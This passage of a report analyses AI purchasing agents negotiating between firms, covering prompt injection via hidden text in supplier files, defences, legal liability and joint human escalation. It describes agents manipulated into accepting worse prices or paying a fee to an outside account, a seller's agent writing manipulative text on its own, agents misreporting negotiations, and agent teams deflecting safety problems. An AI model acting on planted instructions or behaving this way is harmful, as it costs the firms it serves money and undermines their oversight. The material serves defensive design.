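| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did far better than Opus 5 on the known attacks but far worse in this test. A firm choosing a model for its purchasing agent shouldn't rely on either test alone or assume that the most capable model is the safest.

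Attacks are much more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. VentureBeat reported that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so a firm can learn little about its own task from an average rate.

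Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But a regular supplier like Cascade might exchange dozens of messages a month with the retailer's agent and learn exactly how it responds. Cascade also has more to lose than an anonymous attacker, because it has signed those messages and wants to keep the customer.

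None of these tests measures losses like the one in the tent deal. They count an attack as successful only when the agent takes a clearly harmful action, and accepting $94 instead of $91.68 would look like normal business. The true rate of successful manipulation in negotiations could be higher than any figure here, since the attacker needs only a small concession.

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some models have since become much harder to attack, but a firm should still plan for an occasional attack to succeed.

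### Defences a firm can build alone

The retailer can keep Cascade's text away from the agent that makes decisions. A separate model, which has no confidential information and can't accept offers, reads the specification and fills in a form with the price, quantity and delivery date. The negotiating agent receives only the form. Planted text can still cause the first model to fill in the form wrongly, but that model can't reveal the retailer's price ceiling because it doesn't have it.

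Structured messages further limit manipulation, because an offer consisting only of numbers and dates can't carry an instruction. But firms also negotiate over things that don't fit into a form, such as who pays if a zip fails, and a single free-text box is enough to let instructions in again. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test environment for negotiating agents, each offer is a structured contract inside an ordinary message, and a deal closes only when the two sides' contracts are compatible. The surrounding text therefore can't close a deal by itself, but the other agent still reads it and may change its contract as a result.

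Limits on what an agent can accept work best when software outside the model enforces them. Zhang and colleagues instruct the buyer's agent to accept only offers at or below the reserve price. That is fine for an experiment, but in a real purchase, planted text could lead the model to ignore the instruction. Ordinary software that rejects every price above $94 doesn't read the supplier's text, so the text can't change the limit. The software can also block payments to unknown accounts and forbidden clauses. The supplier's agent could still talk the buyer's agent up from $91.68 to $94, so a tighter ceiling limits the damage from both manipulation and poor bargaining.

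The same software can store the buyer's top price so that the agent never sees it. In *From Chats to Markets*, the buyer's instructions instead include the top price and tell the agent never to reveal it. An agent that doesn't know the price can't disclose it, however persuasive the question. It could send each offer to the software, which would answer only "allowed" or "too high". But if the agent passes those answers on, Cascade can find the top price by trying one price after another, so the software should also limit how often the agent asks. An agent that doesn't know its top price may also bargain less well, which a firm can measure in a simulation.

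Probes like Anthropic's add further protection. They cut the number of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

### Defences that need the other firm

Verifying identity keeps out impostors and unverified suppliers such as RidgeLine. A signature also proves that a message came from Cascade's system and that nobody altered it on the way.

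A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is harmless. If Cascade's specification contains planted text, the signature covers that text too. The signature may make things worse if the retailer's engineers let signed documents skip the usual screening. Cascade might also have signed the file without knowing that a stranger had tampered with it.

Signed payment authority has a similar limit. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, which uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to authorise purchases by agents. A signed authority to spend $9,400 on tents can stop a payment of $50,000, but it can't show that the agent would have accepted the $9,400 price without the planted text.

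Identity mainly establishes who is to blame. Cascade is less likely to plant text in a document that carries its name, and the retailer knows whom to sue. The two firms can strengthen this accountability with a clause in their framework agreement that forbids either side from sending text designed to pass as the other's instructions. The retailer could then sue for breach of contract without arguing about whether software can be deceived. The clause should also cover text that a firm's agent writes without being asked, since otherwise Cascade could argue that no employee had designed the text.

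### When the counterparty planted the text

Suppose first that Cascade put the hidden text in its specification, and the retailer's agent accepted $94. The acceptance is still the retailer's, because its agent sent it.

UNCITRAL's guide extends article 8, the optional rule on unexpected actions, to outputs affected by "third-party interference". Cascade is a party to the deal rather than a third party, but the article isn't limited to interference. It could help the retailer if the text had produced an order for 5,000 tents, because Cascade could hardly deny knowing that the retailer didn't expect such an order. The article is a poor fit for the $94 deal, because the retailer had authorised that price and would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

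The retailer's better claim is misrepresentation, which the model law still allows. Text disguised as the retailer's own instruction is a false statement about who wrote it. American contract law generally lets a party undo a contract if the other side obtained it through a fraudulent or material misrepresentation that the party was justified in relying on.

A court should reject any argument from Cascade that nobody relied on the text because no person at the retailer read it. The retailer has to honour what its agent accepts even when nobody read the offer, so it should also be able to complain about how Cascade obtained the acceptance. English criminal law has already dealt with a similar gap, since the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine.

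Cascade could also argue that a careful retailer would have screened the attachments it received. That argument deserves little weight, because Cascade planted the text and could have prevented the whole loss by leaving it out.

The case is harder if Cascade's agent wrote the text by itself because it had found that such text got better prices. The statement is still Cascade's, and using an automated system is no excuse. But fraud normally requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care, and perhaps nobody at Cascade knew it existed. The retailer could probably still undo the deal, because even an innocent misrepresentation can justify that if it is material, but winning damages for fraud would be harder. This seems fair the first time, but if Cascade's staff see a complaint and leave the agent running, they can no longer claim they didn't know.

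### When a stranger planted it

Suppose the same hidden text was instead on an independent review site that the retailer's agent consulted, and Cascade knew nothing about it. The retailer has still paid $232 too much, but Cascade has done nothing wrong.

Under American contract law, as set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party deceived by an outsider can undo the contract unless the other party has given value or materially relied on the deal in good faith and with no reason to know of the deception. If the retailer discovers the text an hour later, before Cascade has done anything, it may be able to cancel. Once Cascade has packed and shipped the tents, the retailer must pay the $94 and pursue the stranger, whom it will probably never find.

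The rule gives firms sensible incentives. The retailer decided which websites its agent could read, and Cascade had no way to check them. If Cascade had to bear the loss, every seller would be at risk from whatever its customers' agents had been reading.

The argument favors the retailer instead if the stranger planted the text in a customer review on Cascade's product page. Cascade controls that page and could have screened it, while the retailer's agent had to read the page to buy the tents. The default rules don't clearly make Cascade pay, so a framework agreement could make each firm responsible for planted text that arrives through its documents and pages. This rule is easier to apply than a general duty of care, because the saved copies show where the text came from.

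A court should also check whether the stranger has ties to Cascade. Somebody who earns a commission from Cascade on every tent sold has a motive to plant such text, and Cascade may be responsible for what its sales agents do.

### When both agents were affected

In the last case, both agents read a freight company's price list that contains planted text. They agree on 100 tents at $91.68 each and add a 4% "settlement fee" of $366.72, which the retailer's system pays to an outside account. Neither firm asked for the fee or gained from it.

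The clause itself causes little trouble. Neither firm wants to enforce it, and a reasonable person at either firm would have found a fee to an unknown account odd. The sale of the tents can remain valid without it.

The retailer paid the money, so it bears the loss unless it can recover the payment from the bank or the thief, or show that Cascade was responsible. Cascade's agent made the same mistake, but that alone doesn't entitle the retailer to half the money from Cascade. Between firms that deal regularly, splitting such losses equally would be fairer and cheaper than arguing about whose agent was deceived by the text first. They would have to agree on that in advance, because after the theft Cascade has no reason to offer its half, $183.36.

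### What each firm could prove

| What the retailer has to show | The retailer's records | Cascade's records |
|---|---|---|
| Its agent read the planted text | A saved copy of the file and a log of what the agent opened | A copy of what Cascade sent |
| The text came from Cascade | Cascade's signature on the message | The same signed message |
| The text changed the price | The agent's reasoning, and repeated runs | Usually nothing |
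| Cascade meant it to | Usually nothing | Instructions to its agent, drafts and staff emails |

The retailer has to save the original file, because a printout or a summary leaves out the text that a person couldn't see. For a website, the agent must save the page when it reads it, because the stranger may remove the text the next day.

The retailer's hardest task is to show that the hidden passage made a difference. The agent's logged reasoning may help, but it doesn't always include what influenced the agent. A better method is to rerun the negotiation 100 times with the specification as Cascade sent it and 100 times with the hidden passage removed, keeping Cascade's offers the same. If the agent accepted $94 in 60 of the first set and 5 of the second, the passage almost certainly raised the chance of a bad deal. The retailer would still have to admit that its agent sometimes accepts $94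 without the passage.

The test works only with the same model, instructions and settings, and a vendor may withdraw a model before the dispute reaches a court. A firm that suspects manipulation should therefore run the test immediately and keep the results with the file.

The retailer can't get evidence of Cascade's purpose without Cascade's cooperation or a court order. It doesn't need that evidence to claim innocent misrepresentation. But a claim of fraud, or one over the 300 pages of terms, may depend on a single email in which somebody at Cascade explained why the document was so long.

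## How a negotiation can be paused and referred to people at both firms

The retailer has already paid by the time it looks for Cascade's emails. Stopping the agents before they commit and letting people decide would be cheaper. Firms have workable designs for this when only their own agent is involved, but when two firms' agents negotiate, each firm can stop only its own, and pausing can reveal its reserve price to the other firm.

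### Escalation inside one firm

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, November 2025) is one of the more detailed designs, a framework for agents that deal with suppliers, property sellers or job candidates. The agent first asks one question meant to narrow things down quickly, such as whether order volume or delivery time affects a supplier's price more. It then gathers information, negotiates and summarises the terms. The negotiation ends in an agreement, no deal, a stall if the other side stops replying, or an escalation, in which the agent hands the decision to a person.

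The agent may not start negotiating until it knows enough, which Zhao and Li measure with a completeness index:

completeness = required facts the agent knows ÷ all required facts

In their hiring example, the agent needs six facts, including the candidate's start date and salary range. If it knows four, the index is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the agent has to ask at least one more question. A fifth answer raises the index to 0.83. A simple count gives every fact equal weight, so the agent could start discussing pay without knowing whether the candidate is allowed to work in the country. Zhao and Li suggest giving critical facts more weight.

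GAIA also has an "authorization boundary", which is much the same as a mandate. An agent with a price band of $50,000 to $60,000 must escalate if the supplier asks for $62,000. It may say it is exploring options, but it may not commit to 500 units by Friday.

The framework's safety rules require an agent to escalate to a person before making any irrevocable offer. Software checks each draft message before it leaves the firm. If the draft contains binding language, the software rewrites it in tentative terms and asks a person to approve it. The software also refers the draft to a person if it goes beyond the boundary. In the tent prototype, by contrast, the person who approved payments saw the deal only after the agent had accepted it.

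The person also needs something specific to decide. In one worked example, a candidate wants $105,000 and the manager has approved at most $100,000. The agent sets out three choices: hold at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, ask for a bigger budget, or keep searching, which would delay the hire by two to four weeks.

GAIA has only one human principal. The other side's staff play no part in the escalation, and the design doesn't keep that side's offer open while the manager decides. Zhao and Li propose tests, such as switching off the message check and counting the violations, but they report no results. In one of their procedures, when the other side asks for too much, the agent tells it the approved range and offers to escalate. That may be fine for a salary band that the employer advertises anyway, but it would be a mistake in a price negotiation, because a supplier that heard the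 retailer's range would ask for the top of it.

### What a second firm adds

Suppose the retailer's agent pauses to ask the retailer's staff about a warranty clause. Cascade's agent gets no reply, lets its offer expire and quotes a higher price when the talks resume. Or Cascade's agent might also be unsure about the clause and ask its sales manager a slightly different question. The people at the two firms then send back conflicting answers.

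Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* calls escalation by a single agent a solved problem and escalation by two opposing agents an open one. It proposes that the agents should recognise when they are both stuck and send a single request that presents all the parties' perspectives. It compares this to emergency doctors who agree that a case is beyond them and bring in a specialist, with the patient's full history. The paper describes a feature that Salesforce had planned but not yet built. The three standards that come closest, A2A, A2CN and AP2, don't provide it either.

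### What the standards provide

A2A (Agent2Agent) is the messaging standard that the tent prototype used. A2CN is a proposed protocol for commercial negotiation. Its developer, cmagorr1, announced it in a 2026 post, *Show HN*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. AP2 is the Agent Payments Protocol.

| | Waiting for a person | Expiry of offers | Proof of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Two waiting states, which only the agent doing the task can set | None, because it doesn't define offers | Signed identity cards, but no standard proof of what an agent may agree to |
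| A2CN | None among the features its developer lists | None among the features its developer lists | A credential showing that the agent may commit its organisation |
| AP2 | The merchant can make the buyer come back and confirm | None, because it covers payment and not bargaining | A signed mandate with the buyer's conditions |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two waiting states, one for missing input and one for missing authorisation. It allows an agent that needs a person's approval to contact that person directly or pass the request to whoever gave it the task, which in a negotiation is the other firm's agent. If Cascade's agent needs permission to go below $89, it makes no sense to ask the retailer, because the retailer benefits from a lower price.

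The waiting states also work for only one side. In the tent purchase, the retailer's agent opens a task with each supplier's agent, and only the supplier's agent can mark that task as waiting. If the retailer's agent needs time, it can say so in a message. A2A also has no place for an offer's expiry date. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the standard defines an agent's card, a task, a message and an artifact, which is whatever the task produces, so an offer is just the content of a message.

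AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, explains that A2A leaves the scope, duration and revocation of an approval to the firms that use it. An agent can't assume that an approval extends to later messages in the same task. If a manager approves $95 a tent for 100 tents, and an hour later the agents discuss 50 more, the manager's agent should ask again unless the firms have defined the approval more broadly. AGNTCY has its own approval tool, which sends a notification to a person's device and waits for an answer, but as of August 2026 nobody had connected it to A2A's waiting state.

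A2CN is better suited to bargaining. The agents take strict turns, sign each offer and stop after a maximum number of rounds. But its developer lists four end states (completed, rejected, withdrawn and impasse), and none of them covers an agent that is waiting for its manager to become available. That agent misses its turn, and the other agent can't tell whether it has paused or is refusing to answer.

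AP2 comes closest to letting one firm call for a person at the other. A buyer can sign a mandate in advance with conditions, such as a maximum price, and it stays open until the agent finds a purchase that meets them. If the merchant isn't sure it can supply what the buyer wants, it can require the buyer to return and confirm. The buyer has no matching right to call in the merchant's staff.

Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal* points out that AP2 can prove an agent had authority to buy but doesn't cover how two agents reach a deal. It proposes a protocol for this, in which every offer has an expiry date and a negotiation can end in several ways that A2CN's developer doesn't mention. Two agents could agree subject to approval, refer the deal to a person, or "park" it with some terms settled and the rest open. Firms could use these outcomes for a joint escalation, but they would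 still have to decide who gets the question and what happens if nobody answers it.

### A joint escalation, step by step

A joint escalation pauses both agents and puts the same question to people at both firms. The procedure below is illustrative, not an existing standard, and assumes that the retailer and Cascade have a framework agreement.

At 10:00 on Tuesday, Cascade's agent has an open offer of 100 tents at $91.68 each. It then proposes $90 each if the retailer agrees to buy all its tents from Cascade for three years.

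1. The framework agreement lists events that oblige an agent to pause, and an exclusivity clause is one of them. The retailer's agent sends a signed notice that identifies the clause and gives no other reason.
2. Cascade's agent acknowledges the notice. Software at each firm then stops its agent from making or accepting offers.
3. The $91.68 offer would have expired at 10:05. Under the agreement, it now stays open until 13:00 on Wednesday.
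4. Software draws up a shared statement of facts from the messages: the two offers, the terms the agents have settled, the text of the clause and the question for the deciders. Each firm checks that its copy matches the other's.
5. Each agent writes a private note to its own staff. The retailer's note mentions the $94 ceiling and Summit's quote of $92.24. Cascade's note mentions the $89 floor.
6. The retailer's head of purchasing and Cascade's sales director, whom the firms named in advance, decide whether the deal should include the clause. Each signs an answer, and the clause needs both signatures.
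7. The deadline is noon on Wednesday.
8. If either person hasn't answered by then, the clause drops out. The agents may resume, and the retailer has an hour left to accept $91.68.

The freeze works only if both firms agree that it has started. The International Data Spaces' contract negotiation standard, which companies use to agree terms for sharing data, requires an acknowledged message for each change of state. If the two sides' records of the state ever differ, the negotiation ends and they must begin again. Restarting is sensible for a new negotiation but harsh for one that has run for a week, so the retailer and Cascade might prefer to return to the last state both had acknowledged.

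Extending the offers matters because agents' deadlines can be far too short for people. In the sample settings in AGIRAILS's *AIP-2.1 quote channel*, the documentation for a commercial negotiation service, a session lasts 300 seconds, so a manager could miss it during a short break. American law already provides for longer extensions. Under section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a merchant that promises in a signed writing to hold an offer open can't withdraw it during that time, up to three months.

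The statement of facts should come from the messages, not from either agent's summary, because agents sometimes misreport their own negotiations. It also needs agreed definitions, because the pause will achieve little if the managers, like the agents, read the same words differently. Salesforce gives the example of a "firm price", which one company's agent means as final and another's treats as an opening bid.

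Under Salesforce's proposal, a request that presented both parties' full perspectives to everyone would show each firm the other's negotiating limits. Separating the shared statement from the private notes avoids this, because the shared statement contains only what both firms have already seen.

Two internet-drafts cover the last three steps for a single organisation, and firms could adapt them. In *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a named person signs an approval that covers one specific action and expires at a set time, and a policy can require several approvers. The retailer and Cascade could require one approver from each firm. In *counter-sign* (2026), a signed default applies if no decision arrives in time.

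If a firm doesn't respond, the default should never commit it to something new. If silence meant consent, Cascade could propose its three-year clause the day before a public holiday and wait. Dropping the clause is safe here because the rest of the deal makes sense without it. If the agents had paused because somebody suspected hidden text in a document, the safer default would be to end the negotiation.

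Without a framework agreement, the retailer can stop its own agent and ask Cascade to wait, but Cascade is free to refuse. Once the agents have committed their firms, it is too late to pause, and the firms can only give notice of an unexpected outcome or go to arbitration.

### What a pause reveals

Pausing over the exclusivity clause was safe because both firms could see it, but pausing over a private price limit is dangerous. Suppose the pump buyer's agent may pay up to $100. It haggles by itself over any offer within that limit and pauses for a person exactly when an offer exceeds it. The seller doesn't know the limit but guesses that it lies between $80 and $112.

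| Seller's offer | Does the buyer's agent pause? | Where the ceiling must be |
|---|---|---|
| $96 | No | $96 to $112 |
| $104 | Yes | $96 to $104 |
| $100 | No | $100 to $104 |
| $102 | Yes | $100 to $102 |
| $101 | Yes | $100 to $101 |

Each offer halves the range, so five offers narrow it from $32 to $1, and twelve would narrow it to less than a cent. The seller can now insist on $100 and keep the whole $20 that the two firms had to divide.

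A price that jumps from $96 to $104 might look odd to anyone reading the messages, but the seller could learn almost as much by making ordinary concessions. If the seller starts at $112 and comes down $4 at a time, the buyer's agent pauses at $112, $108 and $104 and continues at $100. After these four offers, the seller knows that the ceiling is at least $100 and below $104.

An acceptance also reveals that a price is within the ceiling, but it ends the negotiation at that price. With a pause, the seller learns about the ceiling and can still ask for more. A buyer can use the same trick on a seller's agent that pauses whenever an offer falls below its floor.

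A2A can make the leak worse, because an agent that passes an authorisation request to the other side must normally include a message explaining what it needs. If a supplier's agent explained that it needed approval to sell below $89, the buyer would learn that limit without probing.

| When the agent pauses | What the pause reveals about the ceiling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed points, such as after every fourth round | Nothing | People review deals that don't need it |
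| Whenever an offer exceeds the ceiling, and at random otherwise | A good deal, though more slowly | Extra delays |
| For events unrelated to the reserve price | Nothing | The firm must handle high prices some other way |

Scheduled reviews reveal nothing about the current offer because they would have happened anyway. They work only if, between reviews, the agent makes a counteroffer and carries on when offered $101, just as it would with an unattractive $99. They also need to come early enough. If most negotiations finish in three rounds, a review after the fourth will miss them.

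Random pauses only partly hide the buyer's price ceiling. Suppose the agent always pauses for offers above the ceiling and also pauses for 20% of the offers below it. The seller offers $96, which it thinks is as likely to be above the ceiling as below. If the agent pauses, the probability that $96 is above the ceiling rises from 50% to 83%. If the seller repeats the offer and the agent pauses all three times, the probability is above 99%. If the agent ever fails to pause, the seller knows that the price is within the ceiling. Random pauses hide the ceiling completely only if they are equally likely at every price, but then they no longer reliably catch the offers that the firm wanted a person to see.

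Triggers unrelated to the reserve price are better. The firms could agree to pause for an exclusivity clause, a new bank account, an order above a size they both know, or a delivery date that has already passed. The seller learns nothing from such a pause because it can already see the cause.

Sometimes a buyer would willingly pay $101 even though its agent's ceiling is lower, and the agent can check this privately with the buyer's staff. It makes a counteroffer as usual and meanwhile sends the manager a note. If the manager raises the ceiling, the agent can accept $101 in a later round. The agent's reply times must not change, though. If it normally answers in two seconds but takes an hour over $101, the delay gives the seller the same information as a pause. Ordinary software can prevent this by holding every reply until a fixed time, say ten minutes after each offer.

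Agents Unleashed proposes adding limits on the number of rounds and on how fast an agent can make offers, plus checks for sellers that keep pressing an agent for concessions. With a limit of three offers, the pump seller could narrow the buyer's ceiling only to a $4 range, instead of a $1 range. The buyer should count offers across purchases, because otherwise a seller could make three this week and two more next week against the same ceiling.

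So joint escalations suit questions about clauses, identity and suspected tampering, and each firm should settle its price limits in private.

### Pauses as a stalling tactic

If Cascade's offer stays open until Wednesday afternoon, the retailer has 27 hours to look for something cheaper. If Summit drops its price to $90, the retailer can let Cascade's offer lapse, and if tent prices rise, it can still buy from Cascade at $91.68. The right to wait a day hardly matters on 100 tents, but it could be worth a lot of money on a shipload of fertiliser.

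One remedy is to extend only the offers of the firm that asked for the pause. If the retailer's agent asks for it, the retailer's offers stay open while Cascade may withdraw its own. That removes the reward for stalling, but it also penalizes a retailer that has found a real problem. A fairer rule would extend both firms' offers once per negotiation and let the firm that did not ask for the pause decide on any further extension. For goods with volatile prices, the firms could tie the price in an extended offer to a published market price.

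A seller can also use a pause to stall. If Cascade knows that the retailer needs tents by Friday, it can pause on Wednesday to leave the retailer less time to find another supplier. The tent prototype would be particularly vulnerable because its buying agent waits for every supplier's final answer before accepting any offer, so a pause by Cascade would also delay any deal with Summit or Alpine. The retailer should be free to keep negotiating with other suppliers during the pause, and should treat a supplier that misses the deadline as having made no final offer.

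### Too many requests

Salesforce warns that agents which constantly ask for approval defeat the purpose of automation. In the tent prototype, more than half of the runs with language models on both sides paused for a person to decide. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 negotiations a week would get over 500 requests. Even a low rate can produce a lot of work when agents are fast. If 1% of the manufacturer's 12,000 weekend transactions had needed a person's decision, its staff would have found 120 requests on Monday morning. At ten minutes each, these would have taken 20 hours, and the suppliers' staff would have had requests of their own to read.

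People with a queue like that will start approving requests without reading them. A hostile supplier could exploit this by putting a strange clause into every offer, expecting a tired reviewer to let one through.

Salesforce bases the escalation threshold on what is at stake, so agents settle routine decisions alone, while large commitments and legal obligations always go to a person. Zhao and Li acknowledge the same trade-off in GAIA's fixed checks, where stricter checks mean fewer violations but more escalations.

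Firms can also reduce the number of questions they send to reviewers. If 40 suppliers propose the same clause, a reviewer should see it once, with a list of the deals it affects. If the reviewer keeps giving the same answer, the firm should add that answer to its agent's mandate. If a supplier's offers cause far more pauses than its competitors' offers do, that supplier should temporarily lose the right to trigger pauses, and the firm's agent should reject its unusual clauses without referring them. When the review queue is full, the default must still be an outcome that commits neither firm.

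### When each firm assumes that the other is watching

People can become less careful when someone at the other firm is reviewing the same question. The retailer's head of purchasing may assume that Cascade would have noticed a wrong delivery date, while Cascade's sales director assumes the retailer would have, and each signs because they expect the other to sign.

AI agents can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety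 specification for the team.

Putting a single person in charge is harder between two firms with opposing interests. Cascade's sales director has no reason to protect the retailer from a bad price, so the retailer would be unwise to count on it. That person would have to come from a neutral party, such as a marketplace operator.

The two firms can still assign each check to a specific person by listing the checks in their framework agreement and naming the person responsible for each one in the shared statement. Cascade's sales director confirms that the factory can deliver on the date, and the retailer's head of purchasing confirms the quantity. If the bank account has changed since the last order, the head of purchasing also phones Cascade on a number the retailer already had, and nobody pays until that call is made.
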